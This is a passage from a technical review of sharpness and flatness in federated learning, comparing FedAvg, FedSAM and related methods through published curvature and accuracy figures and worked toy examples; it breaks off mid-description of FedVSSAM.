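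If the clients train for longer and reach 8 and −8, the curvature at their endpoints falls to 0.0003. The average is still 0, with a curvature of 0.25, so the ratio of global to client curvature grows from 14 to about 750 even though the global model hasn't changed. A large gap between client and global sharpness is therefore poor evidence that averaging harmed the global model.

The comparison also depends on the radius used to measure sharpness. Within a radius of 0.05, A's loss can rise by 0.0009 from its endpoint, while the global loss can rise by only 0.0003 from the average. A's rise is larger because its endpoint is still on a gentle slope. Within a radius of 1, the global loss can rise more than A's, by 0.12 compared with 0.03.

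Real images contain features that separate the classes. We can add one to the example by giving the model a second weight, u, which raises the log-odds of "dog" for dogs and lowers it for cats. The log-odds are then w + u for a dog and w − u for a cat. Starting from zero, A might move to (2, 2) and B to (−2, 2), where each again gives its own animal a probability of 98% and has a λ_max of 0.035. Their average is (0, 2), which classifies both animals correctly with 88% confidence. Its λ_max is 0.105, three times that of the clients. Here, though, the sharpness is temporary, because further rounds increase u, which makes the model more confident and moves the curvature toward zero.

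So an averaged model can be sharp because the joint task is hard or because training on it is unfinished. Either could apply to the 2022 global models, which classified between 25% and 51% of test images correctly.

### A later measurement that points the other way

Caldarola and colleagues (2024) reported λ_max for five FedAvg clients on CIFAR-100, each with images from one class. They computed it twice for each client's weights at the end of local training, once on the client's own images and once on all clients' images.

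| Class the client held | λ_max on its own data | λ_max on all data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sea | 251 | 225 |
| Snail | 91 | 267 |
| Bear | 108 | 215 |
| Skyscraper | 613 | 300 |
| Possum | 38 | 260 |
| Mean | 220 | 253 |

These clients all have a λ_max far above the earlier maximum of 14. The global model's λ_max of 66 is far below both means, so in this experiment averaging sharp client models gave a flatter global one. Both papers use the same data split and number of rounds, so these cannot explain the conflict.

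One clue is that λ_max varies erratically when measured on a client's own data. Two of the CIFAR-10 clients in the same paper held only airplanes, and their models had λ_max values of 9 and 484 on their own data. On all the data, the same two models had similar values, 239 and 270. The formula p(1 − p) may explain this. During local training, a one-class client's predictions go from uncertain to confident, so its curvature is high at first and then almost vanishes. Its λ_max on its own data therefore depends heavily on how far training has progressed after its few local steps.

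The later figures also show a flaw in the original comparison, which changes the data and the weights at the same time. The 2024 measurement separates the two changes. Measuring the clients' models on all the data instead of their own raised the mean λ_max from 220 to 253, and averaging their weights then lowered it to 66. In the dog-and-cat model with one weight, the corresponding values are 0.0177, 0.0177 and 0.25, so the whole increase comes from averaging the weights. The 2022 paper does not give λ_max for the clients' models on all the data, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between 14 and 94 is due to averaging.

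### Barriers between client models

Averaging can also fail because the loss is high between two good models. The height of this loss barrier between models w₁ and w₂ is

max over t from 0 to 1 of L((1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂) − (1 − t)L(w₁) − t·L(w₂)

The loss barrier between two models is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds the linear interpolation of their two losses. If there is no barrier, the models are said to share a basin, or to have linear mode connectivity. *Server Averaging for Federated Learning* (2021) uses barriers to explain FedAvg's trouble with heterogeneous data: the clients reach separate optima of a non-convex loss, and the average of these optima has a high loss.

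Ordinary mode connectivity is a weaker property. It requires only some path of low loss between the models, and that path may be curved, whereas averaging needs a straight one. For example, the loss (x² + y² − 1)² is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1, so an arc of zero loss connects any two models on it. If the models are 20 degrees apart, their average lies just inside the circle and has a loss of only 0.0009. If they are 90 degrees apart, the loss at the average is 0.25, and if they are on opposite sides, it is 1.

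Barriers explain high loss better than they explain high λ_max. At the centre of the circle, the loss curves downward in every direction and λ_max is −4, compared with 8 on the circle. The average is a very bad model, but it is at a local maximum of the loss, not in a sharp minimum. In a model with more weights, the loss could still curve steeply upward in other directions, but the barrier wouldn't be the reason.

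Caldarola and colleagues plotted the test error on the plane through three FedAvg client models after training. At α = 1000, a region of low error connected the models. At α = 0, the models were in regions with different error levels. Caldarola and colleagues conclude that FedAvg was averaging models too far apart to give a meaningful result, but this goes further than their evidence. Two models can have different errors without a barrier between them, and the global model classified at least 30% of test images correctly in a task with 100 classes, where guessing gives 1%.

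By contrast, the test loss and test error plots in *Understanding and Improving Model Averaging in Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) show the client models closely surrounding the global model within one basin. The global model does better than any of them, but it can still lie away from the basin's lowest point. The paper also breaks the global model's expected loss down into five factors. After early training, the two dominant factors are the clients' losses on data they do not hold and the largest distance between a client model and the global model.

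Distance matters in the circle example too, and FedAvg limits how far apart the clients move, because they all begin a round from the same weights and, in the 2022 experiments, take eight small steps. McMahan and colleagues' digit classifiers averaged badly only when they started from different random weights. The supplement to *Beyond Local Sharpness* compares the final global models of two closely related federated methods, trained with one class per client, and finds no barrier between them. That test compared global models, not clients within a round, but together with Zhou and colleagues' plots it makes barriers an unlikely general explanation for sharp averages.

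### Few clients and many local steps

In practice, the server averages only the models from clients that took part in the round. With α = 0, each of the 100 clients in the 2022 experiments held a different class, so a round with five clients left out 95 classes. Each client took part once every 20 rounds on average, and had about an 8% chance of missing 50 rounds in a row. Caldarola and colleagues observed that after each round, the global model was very accurate on one class and had forgotten others. Accuracy rose from 30.3% with 5 clients per round to 36.7% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. At α = 1000, where any few clients represent the rest, accuracy stayed at about 50% regardless of the number of clients per round.

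This does not always raise λ_max. If only client A takes part in the one-weight example, the new global model is at w = 4. The global loss rises from 0.69 to 2.02, but the curvature, which is λ_max here, falls from 0.25 to 0.0177. Sharpness at a radius of 0.05 is nearly 80 times as high at w = 4 as at w = 0, because it also takes the slope into account.

More local training made the 2022 global models sharper and less accurate. Doubling the number of local passes raised λ_max by 18% at α = 0 and by 12% at α = 1000. With 5 clients per round, it also lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points at α = 0 and 1.2 points at α = 1000. Differences in the clients' class mixes can explain the larger accuracy loss at α = 0, but not why λ_max also rose at α = 1000, where all clients had nearly the same mix. It may have risen there because each client overfits its own 500 images.

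Two further sources of sharpness, privacy noise and low-rank adapters, belong with the question of noisy updates.

### Is the averaged model at a minimum at all?

The model with a λ_max of 94 was probably still on a slope, although papers often describe FedAvg as converging to sharp minima. Training at α = 0 converged when Caldarola and colleagues allowed ten times as many rounds. λ_max also fell during training at α = 0.5 and α = 1000, but much less clearly at α = 0. The value of 94 was therefore measured on a model still in training, like the two-weight model at (0, 2).

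Extra rounds do not necessarily bring FedAvg to the minimum either. Sun and Tao compare the average direction of the clients' local steps with the true global gradient at the start of the round. They show that the difference between the two is at most

L × (root-mean-square distance of the clients from the starting weights during local training)

where L again bounds how fast the clients' gradients change. At the global minimum the clients' gradients cancel. In the one-weight example they are −0.5 and 0.5. Once the clients have moved, their gradients may no longer cancel, and the averaged update can push the model away from the minimum.

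In the dog-and-cat example, the clients are mirror images of each other, so their gradients keep cancelling and the average stays at the minimum even though that minimum is sharp. With the two parabolic clients, the average misses the minimum, but the curvature there is the same as everywhere else. Missing the minimum and having a high λ_max can therefore each occur without the other.

### When averaging flattens a model

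The clearest example of averaging helping comes from training in data centres. Local SGD works like FedAvg, except that all workers draw their examples from the same training set. In parallel SGD, the workers instead average their gradients after every step. *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data.

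Local SGD gave better test accuracy than parallel SGD when the learning rate was small, training was long enough, and the number of local steps was tuned to the learning rate. At the learning rate that was best for parallel SGD, averaging every 750 steps improved test accuracy by 1.1% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, averaging every 26 steps improved it by 0.3%. The benefit disappeared at large learning rates, and local SGD was often worse early in training. On ImageNet, accuracy also fell again when the workers took too many steps between averages.

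These conditions help settle an earlier dispute. Some researchers had found that switching from parallel to local SGD after the first learning rate cut improved accuracy, while others found that it reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Gu and colleagues point out that the learning rate is still too large if the switch comes too early, and that too few steps remain for the benefit to build up if it comes too late.

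Their explanation applies once training has reached the floor of a valley in the loss, where many different weights fit the data about equally well. Gradient noise then moves the model along the floor, with a systematic drift toward flatter places. They derive equations for this slow movement and show that more local steps strengthen the drift without increasing the random movement. Sharpness therefore falls faster than under parallel SGD. The accuracy experiments support this account only indirectly, because the claim that stronger drift improves accuracy is a hypothesis.

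A simple valley shows how averaging can strengthen the drift. Let the loss be ½c(x)y², where x is the position along the valley floor, y is the distance from the floor and c(x) is the steepness of the walls. The slope along the valley is ½c′(x)y², so gradient descent moves along the valley toward where the walls are less steep. The direction is the same on both sides of the floor because y is squared.

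Suppose noise has moved each of 16 workers about 0.4 from the valley floor, each to a random side. The slope along the valley is then 0.08c′(x) for every worker, so they all drift toward the flatter part, and averaging preserves this drift. Their displacements from the floor mostly cancel, leaving the average only about 0.1 away. If the workers had averaged after every step, they would all have stayed about 0.1 from the floor, where the slope is 0.005c′(x). Local steps therefore make the drift sixteen times as strong.

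### What separates the two cases

For a model with one weight, a short calculation shows when averaging flattens and when it sharpens. Let f be the global loss, w̄ the average and V the weighted variance of the clients' endpoints around it. If the endpoints are not too far apart, then

(mean of f″ at the endpoints) − f″(w̄) ≈ ½ · f⁗(w̄) · V

The first-order terms cancel because the endpoints' deviations from their average sum to zero. What remains depends on the fourth derivative, f⁗, which is positive if the curvature increases away from the average and negative if it decreases.

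The loss w⁴ has curvature 12w², which is 12 at the endpoints 1 and −1 and zero at their average. This basin has a flat floor and walls that get steeper, so clients that stop partway up the walls have a flatter average. Such a basin is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' plots of clients surrounding the global model, and with the drop in λ_max from 253 to 66 in the 2024 measurement. By contrast, in the dog-and-cat example with one weight, the fourth derivative at the average is −0.125. The loss curves most in the middle and straightens out on both sides, so averaging moves the model to the sharpest point.

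This condition compares the global loss with itself at different weights. For the client models' flatness on their own data to carry over as well, the clients' losses must resemble the global loss. Workers in local SGD have similar losses because they all train on the same data, and a small learning rate helps keep them close together. Clients that each hold only one class have losses unlike the global loss. Their models can become flat by predicting that class more confidently, which has little bearing on the curvature of the global loss.

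FedAvg at α = 1000 is close to local SGD, yet its λ_max in the 2022 table was 106 and rose when clients trained for longer between averages. These results don't necessarily contradict the findings on local SGD. Each client still sampled only its own 500 images, and Gu and colleagues found that the benefit of local SGD depends on the combination of learning rate, training length and number of local steps. The 2022 table compares one local pass with two but has no entry for averaging after every step, so the λ_max of 106 doesn't show whether averaging sharpened the model, flattened it or made no difference.

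## Does making each client's model flat make the global model flat?

Making each client's model flat only partly flattens the global model. Training the clients with SAM has lowered the global model's λ_max in most published measurements, but accuracy sometimes stayed the same or even fell. Each client searches for the weight change that most increases the loss on its own data, and that change may raise the global loss only slightly, or even reduce it.

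### FedSAM, FedASAM and MoFedSAM

FedSAM changes only the local steps of FedAvg. For each batch, a client takes a SAM step on its own loss instead of an ordinary gradient step, which requires two gradient computations rather than one. The server still averages the returned models, and messages stay the same size.

FedASAM, from Caldarola and colleagues, takes its uphill step within the region used to define adaptive sharpness, which lets large weights move further than small ones. To first order, the step in that region that raises the loss most moves each weight in proportion to the loss's slope along that weight times the square of the weight's size. If two weights of 2 and 0.1 have the same slope, SAM moves them equally far, while FedASAM moves the larger one 400 times as far.

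MoFedSAM, from Qu and colleagues, adds momentum. Each local step follows the direction

v = β·g̃ + (1 − β)·Δ

where g̃ is the client's gradient at the uphill point and Δ is the average direction of the clients' steps in the previous round. Qu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so Δ gets nine times the weight of the client's own gradient. The uphill step still depends only on the client's data. The server has to send Δ along with the model, which doubles the download.

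### The original accuracy gains

Qu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.6 and about 20 of 100 clients per round. FedAvg reached 53.6% accuracy, FedSAM 54.7% and MoFedSAM 56.6%. FedCM, which uses the same kind of momentum as MoFedSAM but without SAM, reached 55.5%, so most of MoFedSAM's gain over FedAvg came from momentum. SAM added about 1.1 percentage points with or without momentum.

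FedSAM also needed fewer rounds to reach 50% accuracy, 245 against FedAvg's 302. But each of its local steps takes twice as much computation, so the clients did about 1.6 times as much in total. MoFedSAM needed only 124 rounds and less total computation than FedAvg.

Caldarola and colleagues tested a wider range of heterogeneity with their small convolutional network. These are their test accuracies with 5 clients per round:

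| Dataset | α | FedAvg | FedSAM | FedASAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 30.25% | 31.04% | 36.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 40.43% | 44.73% | 45.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1000 | 49.92% | 54.01% | 54.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 65.00% | 70.16% | 73.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 69.24% | 73.52% | 75.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 84.46% | 84.58% | 84.77% |

FedAvg made one local pass per round here. It could have made two with equal computation, but the second pass lowered its accuracy, so the table gives the one-pass results.

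On CIFAR-100, FedSAM gained about four points, except when each client had only one class (α = 0). In that case it gained 0.8 points, and the gain disappeared with 20 clients per round. On CIFAR-10, however, the gain was largest at α = 0 and almost zero on homogeneous data, so heterogeneity doesn't always cancel the benefit of SAM.

Caldarola and colleagues also argue that heterogeneous federated training gains more from flat minima than centralised training does. In their centralised runs on CIFAR-100, SAM added 3.0 points and its adaptive version, ASAM, added 3.5. At α = 0, FedASAM's gain of 5.8 points supports their claim, but FedSAM's gain of 0.8 does not.

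FedSAM and FedASAM both made the global model flatter in that setting. λ_max, the curvature in the direction of greatest curvature, was 93.5 with FedAvg, 70.3 with FedSAM and 30.1 with FedASAM. FedSAM reduced λ_max by a quarter but improved accuracy very little.

### How a client's worst step can miss

Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, and at the current weight client A's loss has slope 3 and client B's has slope −1. The global slope is their average, 1, so the global loss rises to the right. SAM's uphill step moves A to the right and B to the left. With ρ = 0.05, A's step raises the global loss by about 0.05 and B's lowers it by about 0.05. The steps are equally long, even though B's slope is only a third as steep, because SAM divides each gradient by its length.

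When two clients step uphill in opposite directions, their responses to curvature can cancel. Suppose both losses have a curvature of 10, and the slope is 3 for A and −1 for B, so the global slope is 1. SAM on the global loss would use the slope 0.05 to the right, which is 1.5 because the curvature adds 0.5. In FedSAM, A steps right and uses a slope of 3.5, while B steps left and uses −1.5. These average to 1, the same slope FedAvg would have used.

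FedSAM can do worse than this. If B's curvature rises to 30, the global loss becomes more sharply curved. SAM on the global loss would then use a slope of 2 and take a larger step, but FedSAM's average slope is 0.5, so it takes a smaller one.

With many weights, a client's step can also be mostly sideways. To first order, it raises the global loss by

ρ · ‖∇F‖ · cos θ

where ∇F is the global gradient and θ is the angle between it and the client's gradient. If 100 equally weighted clients had gradients of the same length, all at right angles to each other, cos θ would be 0.1 for every client. Each client's step would then raise the global loss by only a tenth as much as the worst shared step.

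The same thing can happen between batches on a single client. Xiao and colleagues use "friendly adversary", a term from work on centralised SAM, for a weight change that is meant to raise one batch's loss but lowers another's. This happens when the two batches' gradients point in opposing directions. Clients with identical data distributions can therefore still take poor uphill steps if their batches are noisy.

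Local training adds another error. After the first local step, a client's weights differ from the global model's, but the client searches around its own weights for the change that raises the loss most. Even a perfect search would therefore measure sharpness around the client's weights rather than the global model's.

### Three measures of mismatch

Three papers try to put a number on this mismatch, under similar names but with quite different definitions.

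Lee and Yoon (2024), in *Rethinking the Flat Minima Searching in Federated Learning*, define flatness discrepancy as

| [max F(w + δ) − F(w)] − Σᵢ pᵢ [max Fᵢ(wᵢ + δᵢ) − Fᵢ(wᵢ)] |

Here w is the global model, wᵢ is client i's model after local training, pᵢ is its weight in the average, and each maximum is over parameter changes of length at most ρ. The formula compares the global model's sharpness on all the data with the average sharpness of the client models, each on its own data. A score of zero means the two are equal, but both could still be very sharp. Because of the absolute value, the score doesn't show which is sharper.

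Lee and Yoon derive an upper bound on the discrepancy, to first order in ρ:

ρσ + Lρ · Σᵢ pᵢ‖w − wᵢ‖

The number σ limits how far a client's gradient can differ from the global gradient at the same weights, and L limits how fast the gradients change. (The published bound uses σ², but the paper's assumptions give σ.) Heterogeneity and client drift therefore both allow a larger discrepancy, though neither has to produce one.

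Flatness distance comes from Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Local and Global Flatness for Federated Learning*, the paper that introduced the FedNSAM method. It is the expected value of

(1/N) · Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²

where N is the number of clients and w̄ is the average of their models. Despite its name, it contains neither a loss nor a curvature. It measures how far the clients have drifted apart, like the variance V in the previous section, so it can't settle by itself whether averaging makes the model sharper or flatter.

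Flatness incompatibility, the variance across clients of the rise in each client's own loss, came up earlier. All clients start from the same weights and take one uphill step using a batch gradient. The result measures a spread between clients, and it would be zero if every client were equally sharp. Xiao and colleagues prove that its expected value is at most

(3ρ²/N) · Σᵢ E[‖aᵢ‖² + 4‖bᵢ‖²] + ¾L²ρ⁴

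The vector aᵢ is the difference between client i's full gradient and the global gradient, so it represents heterogeneity. The vector bᵢ is the difference between the client's batch gradient and its full gradient, so it represents batch noise. Batch noise counts four times as much as heterogeneity in this bound.

The slope example shows that the three measures have little in common. The table assumes two equal clients with straight-line losses, no batch noise, ρ = 0.05, and a flatness distance measured after one local step with a learning rate of 0.1.

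| Clients' slopes | Global sharpness | Flatness discrepancy | Flatness distance | Flatness incompatibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 3 and −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0 |

From top to bottom in this example, the clients disagree more and both discrepancy and distance rise, but the global loss gets flatter. Incompatibility is the same for slopes 3 and 1 as for slopes 3 and −1, although both clients' uphill steps raise the global loss in the first pair and only one does in the second. For slopes 3 and −3, incompatibility is zero, but the upper bound is 0.0675, the highest of the three. A rising bound is therefore weak evidence that incompatibility itself rises with heterogeneity.

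### Discrepancy and accuracy on CIFAR-100

Lee and Yoon measured FedSAM's discrepancy using the same kind of small network as Caldarola and colleagues, with 5 of 100 clients per round for 20,000 rounds.

| α | FedSAM's flatness discrepancy | FedSAM's accuracy | FedAvg's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.04 | 54.06% | 50.41% |
| 0.005 | 0.15 | 42.28% | 38.15% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 29.43% | 29.35% |

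They appear to count α separately for each class. With 100 classes, their 0.005 and 10 would then equal 0.5 and 1000 on the scale used so far, the same values Caldarola and colleagues used. The results also agree, with FedSAM gaining about four points at the two larger values of α and almost nothing at α = 0, where each client had one class. Accuracy at α = 0 had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points over the last 100 rounds, so neither group's gain there is clearly different from zero.

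As α fell, discrepancy rose and accuracy dropped. But FedAvg's accuracy dropped by 21 points over the same range without any uphill steps, so most of FedSAM's 25-point drop probably has causes other than badly aimed perturbations. It is more informative to compare methods at the same level of heterogeneity, as in these results for α = 0:

| Method | Flatness discrepancy | λ_max | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
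| FedAvg | 0.39 | 81.6 | 29.35% |
| FedSAM | 0.33 | 43.3 | 29.43% |
| FedASAM | 0.24 | 25.5 | 34.43% |
| MoFedSAM | 0.13 | 15.1 | 29.02% |

FedSAM nearly halved λ_max but did not change accuracy. MoFedSAM had a third of FedAvg's discrepancy and less than a fifth of its λ_max, yet was slightly less accurate. But on homogeneous data, FedSAM cut λ_max from 103 to 25 and raised accuracy by almost four points.

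The λ_max figures may be unreliable, because the paper repeats most of them for CIFAR-10 and one of the two sets is probably a copying error. However, Caldarola and colleagues also measured a fall under FedSAM in their earlier work.

MoFedSAM did much better with more clients. With 20 per round, its accuracy at α = 0 was 41.3%, compared with 36.9% for FedSAM. Lee and Yoon attribute this to the momentum, which fluctuates from round to round when few clients take part. With five one-class clients, Δ reflects only five classes, and the next round's clients follow it even if they hold none of those classes.

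High loss also seems to be a problem for the global model. In their loss plots for FedSAM at α = 0, the client model they plot reaches a loss below 0.001 on its own data, but the global model's loss is about 2.7. Giving all 100 classes equal probability would result in a loss of 4.6. Flattening the region around the global model would not by itself make its predictions much better.

### When FedSAM does worse than FedAvg

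Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced FedSWA in *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning with Highly Heterogeneous Data* and found that FedSAM usually performs worse than FedAvg when heterogeneity is high. They trained on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 rounds, with 10 of 100 clients per round and 50 local steps.

| Network | α | FedAvg | FedSAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 45.8% | 40.1% |
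| ResNet-18 | 0.3 | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.6 | 54.2% | 51.9% or 47.8% |
| VGG-11 | 0.6 | 48.9% | 51.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.6 | 41.2% | 47.9% |

The paper gives two figures for FedSAM with ResNet-18 at α = 0.6. If 51.9% is right, FedSAM's deficit shrinks steadily as the data becomes more alike, but if 47.8% is right, the deficit is larger at α = 0.6 than at α = 0.1. A paper by Liu, Shang and colleagues, which has the same first author as the FedSWA paper and uses nearly the same set-up, also reports 47.8%. Its deficits are 5.6, 6.5 and 6.4 points at α = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. On those numbers, FedSAM does badly with this network at every level of heterogeneity tested.

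The heterogeneity is also milder than it looks if these papers count α per class too, because 0.1 then corresponds to 10 on the scale of Caldarola and colleagues. A typical client's images would then span about ten classes, compared with one or two in the setting where FedSAM gained four points with a small network. High heterogeneity alone can't explain why FedSAM loses in one case and wins in the other.

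Missing clients cannot explain FedSAM's lower accuracy either. When ten clients all took part in every round, Liu, Liu and colleagues measured 58.2% for FedAvg and 48.3% for FedSAM. MoFedSAM's results depend heavily on the set-up. It should benefit from full participation because Δ then covers every client's data, but its accuracy fell to 37.9%. With 10 of 100 clients per round, it had beaten FedAvg at all three values of α, while with VGG-11 it failed to train.

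The choice of network matters, because FedSAM gained 6.7 points with LeNet-5 under the same conditions in which it lost with ResNet-18. But the network doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qu and colleagues found a small gain with ResNet-18 at α = 0.6. They used larger batches, more clients per round and an uphill radius of 0.5, and any of these could have contributed. Larger batches, for example, reduce the noise in each client's uphill direction.

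Lee and Yoon's experiments with ResNet-18 do show an effect of heterogeneity, because the network stayed the same while the clients' data varied. In one set of runs, they removed the network's batch normalisation layers and used 20 clients per round. FedSAM beat FedAvg by 14 points on nearly homogeneous data and by 7 points at their α of 0.005, but lost by 9 points when each client had only one class.

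FedSAM has had mixed results with large pretrained models. On Tiny ImageNet at α = 0.1, Liu, Liu and colleagues found it half a point ahead with a vision transformer. Liu, Shang and colleagues found it about a point ahead with the same architecture after 100 rounds, but six points behind with Swin-Small, another transformer.

It is unclear whether FedASAM is a safer choice than FedSAM. It beat FedSAM in every setting in the table from Caldarola and colleagues, but in the FedSWA paper its accuracy is two points above FedAvg's at α = 0.1 and six points below at α = 0.3. The FedSWA paper's three accuracies for FedASAM are almost identical to those Liu, Shang and colleagues report for a different method, FedGAMMA, so one of the papers may have mislabelled them.

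Tuning could explain part of the disagreement. As the radius ρ approaches zero, FedSAM's uphill step vanishes and the method becomes FedAvg. With a small enough radius and the same learning rate, its accuracy should be close to FedAvg's, at twice the computation. A deficit of six points shows that the chosen settings harmed training, but not that every radius would have.

The two papers also describe FedSAM's failure differently. Liu, Liu and colleagues say that it finds a flat region with a high loss, while Liu, Shang and colleagues say that its global model is not at a flat minimum. Both rely largely on loss plots. Lee and Yoon's λ_max values for ResNet-18 at α = 0 fit the first description better. FedSAM's global model was flatter than FedAvg's, with a λ_max of 44 compared with 96, but its accuracy with 5 clients per round was lower, at 16.0% compared with 17.0%.

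## How can training aim at the flatness of the global loss?

To flatten the global loss f directly, the clients would have to run SAM on f itself, each taking the same uphill step, ρ·∇f/‖∇f‖, before computing a gradient. Neither the clients nor the server has access to ∇f, because a client can compute only the gradient of its own loss, and the server receives weights only after several local steps, usually from a small fraction of the clients.

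Finding the uphill direction of the global loss exactly would take an exchange with every client at every local step. Caldarola and colleagues describe an approximation that needs only two exchanges per round. The server sends out the global model, collects the trained models and uses their pseudo-gradient as the uphill direction. It then perturbs the global model in that direction, sends it to the same clients and uses their second reply for the update. This doubles communication and local training, and the clients must stay online for both exchanges.

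Six published methods need only one exchange because they estimate the uphill direction from earlier rounds. FedLESAM, FedGloSS, FedNSAM, FedGF and FedVSSAM estimate it from the recent movement of the global model, while FedSMOO estimates it from perturbations that the clients send back. Some methods use the estimate only in the client's uphill step, others also use it in the descent step, and FedGloSS moves the perturbation to the server.

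### The way back as an uphill direction

Training moves the global model downhill, so the way back to an earlier model is roughly uphill. If w_prev is the previous global model and w the current one, the estimated perturbation is

ε = ρ · (w_prev − w) / ‖w_prev − w‖

With plain averaging, w_prev − w is the previous round's pseudo-gradient.

For the two clients with slopes 3 and −1 and a curvature of 10, the global slope is 1, so descent moves the model left and a good estimate points right for both clients. With ρ = 0.05, A then uses a slope of 3.5 and B a slope of −0.5. The average is 1.5, the same slope that SAM would use on the global loss. FedSAM gives an average of only 1 because B steps left.

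The estimate is wrong if the last round's clients were unrepresentative. If only client B had taken part, the model would have moved right, and the estimate would point left, where the global loss falls.

Estimating the uphill direction from past movement can also go wrong when every client takes part. On the flat parabola ½w², suppose the model starts to the right of the minimum and moves left in small steps. The previous model always lies to the right, so the perturbation remains +ρ even after the model has passed zero. The model settles at −ρ because the perturbed weight there is zero, where the slope is also zero. With ρ = 0.05 it ends up at −0.05, whereas SAM with the true gradient stayed within 0.001 of the minimum. Batch noise and changing clients make an exact stall unlikely in practice, but past movement is still a poor guide to the uphill direction near a minimum.

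### FedLESAM and FedGloSS

Fan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Estimated Global Perturbations are Better than Local Perturbations*, introduced FedLESAM, which applies this estimate on the clients:

1. The server sends the global model w to the selected clients.
2. Client i looks up w_old, the global model it received the last time it took part, and sets ε = ρ·(w_old − w)/‖w_old − w‖.
3. For each batch, the client computes its gradient at wᵢ + ε and applies it to wᵢ.
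4. The client returns wᵢ and stores w as its new w_old. The server averages as in FedAvg.

The client has ε before local training starts, so each local step takes one gradient computation instead of SAM's two. The published algorithm sets w_old to zero at the start, so a client's first perturbation just shrinks all its weights.

FedGloSS, from Caldarola and colleagues, applies the perturbation on the server:

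1. The server sets ε = ρ·Δ_prev/‖Δ_prev‖, where Δ_prev is the previous round's pseudo-gradient.
2. It sends out w + ε instead of w.
3. The clients train from there with any optimiser, and the server computes the new pseudo-gradient Δ relative to w + ε.
4. The server applies Δ to the unperturbed model: w ← w − η_s·Δ, where η_s is the server's learning rate.

FedLESAM keeps ε fixed throughout a client's local training, so the perturbed point wᵢ + ε follows ordinary gradient descent from w + ε. The client's update is the same as if it had received w + ε and trained normally. Ignoring weight decay, FedLESAM is therefore the same as FedGloSS with ordinary client training and no regulariser when every client takes part in every round and η_s is 1.

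FedGloSS does have a regulariser, which it shares with FedDyn, an earlier method for reducing client drift. Each client keeps a vector vᵢ between rounds and takes the local step

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · [g − vᵢ + τ(wᵢ − w)]

where g is its gradient, w the model it received and τ a constant. After local training it updates vᵢ ← vᵢ − τ(wᵢ − w). If local training runs until the bracket is zero, the new vᵢ equals the client's own gradient. In the first section's example, the global minimum is at w = 2, where client A's slope is −2 and client B's is 6. Once v_A = −2 and v_B = 6, the corrected slopes at that point are both zero and neither client drifts away from it.

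The regulariser also makes successive pseudo-gradients more alike, which improves the estimate of ε. Caldarola and colleagues tracked the distance between the estimated perturbation and the one the two-exchange version would have used. With the regulariser, this distance was smaller and stayed constant after an initial phase. They conclude that the steepest direction is largely stable, but a constant distance could also mean that the direction changes by the same amount every round.

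### FedNSAM

FedNSAM, from Liu and colleagues, replaces the last move with a momentum vector m, a fading sum of all past moves. After each round the server computes

m ← βm + average of (wᵢ − w),  w ← w + m

where β is between 0 and 1. The next round's clients then do the following for each batch:

1. Look ahead to wᵢ + βm. This is Nesterov extrapolation, a standard way to speed up gradient descent.
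2. Step back by ρ·m/‖m‖, which serves as the uphill perturbation.
3. Compute the gradient at the resulting point and apply it to wᵢ.

Because m points downhill, steps 1 and 2 move in opposite directions along the same line. Together they shift the weights by β‖m‖ − ρ in the direction of m. If β = 0.8, ‖m‖ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, for example, the client computes its gradient at a point 0.35 from its own weights in the estimated downhill direction. Unless ρ is larger than β‖m‖, the perturbation only shortens the look-ahead, and the client never computes its gradient uphill of its own weights. Any improvement over FedSAM could then come from momentum and have little to do with sharpness.

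### FedGF and FedVSSAM

FedGF and FedVSSAM combine the shared estimate with the client's own gradient. In FedGF, from Lee and Yoon, a client works with two perturbed models:

1. The perturbed global model is w̃ = w + ρ·(w_prev − w)/‖w_prev − w‖, which stays fixed for the round.
2. For each batch, the perturbed local model is w̃ᵢ = wᵢ + ρ·g/‖g‖, as in FedSAM.
3. The client computes its gradient at c·w̃ + (1 − c)·w̃ᵢ and applies it to wᵢ.

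With c = 0 this is FedSAM. In each round the server measures client divergence, the average distance between the model it sent out and the models it got back, and it sets c to the share of recent rounds in which that distance exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for CIFAR-100, and the window of recent rounds was 10, 30 or 50. On nearly homogeneous data c stayed at zero, and with one class per client it climbed to 1.

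Setting c to 1 changes the perturbation and also makes the client compute every gradient of the round at the same point, w̃, no matter how far its own weights have moved. Its eight local steps add up to one long step along a gradient averaged over eight batches, so the round amounts to a single SAM-like step on the participating clients' combined loss. This removes much of the client drift, because clients no longer compute gradients at weights already adapted to their own data.

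An experiment with fixed values of c fits this explanation. With one class per client on CIFAR-100 and 5 of 100 clients per round, accuracy was 29.4% at c = 0 and 44.4% at c = 1. On nearly homogeneous data, where local steps do more good than harm, accuracy fell from 54.1% at c = 0 to 46.7% at c = 1. Mixing the two equally did worse than c = 0 in both cases. The adaptive rule reached 45.4% and 54.2%, so it chose a value close to the better extreme each time. The 15-point gain from c = 1 on the one-class data doesn't measure the value of a better perturbation, because the same change also reduced drift.

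FedVSSAM, from Xiao and colleagues, mixes directions instead of models. The server sends out w and a shared direction h, and for each batch the client takes these steps:

1. Mix the client's gradient g with the shared direction, hᵢ = (1 − γ)h + γg, and move uphill by ρ·hᵢ/‖hᵢ‖.
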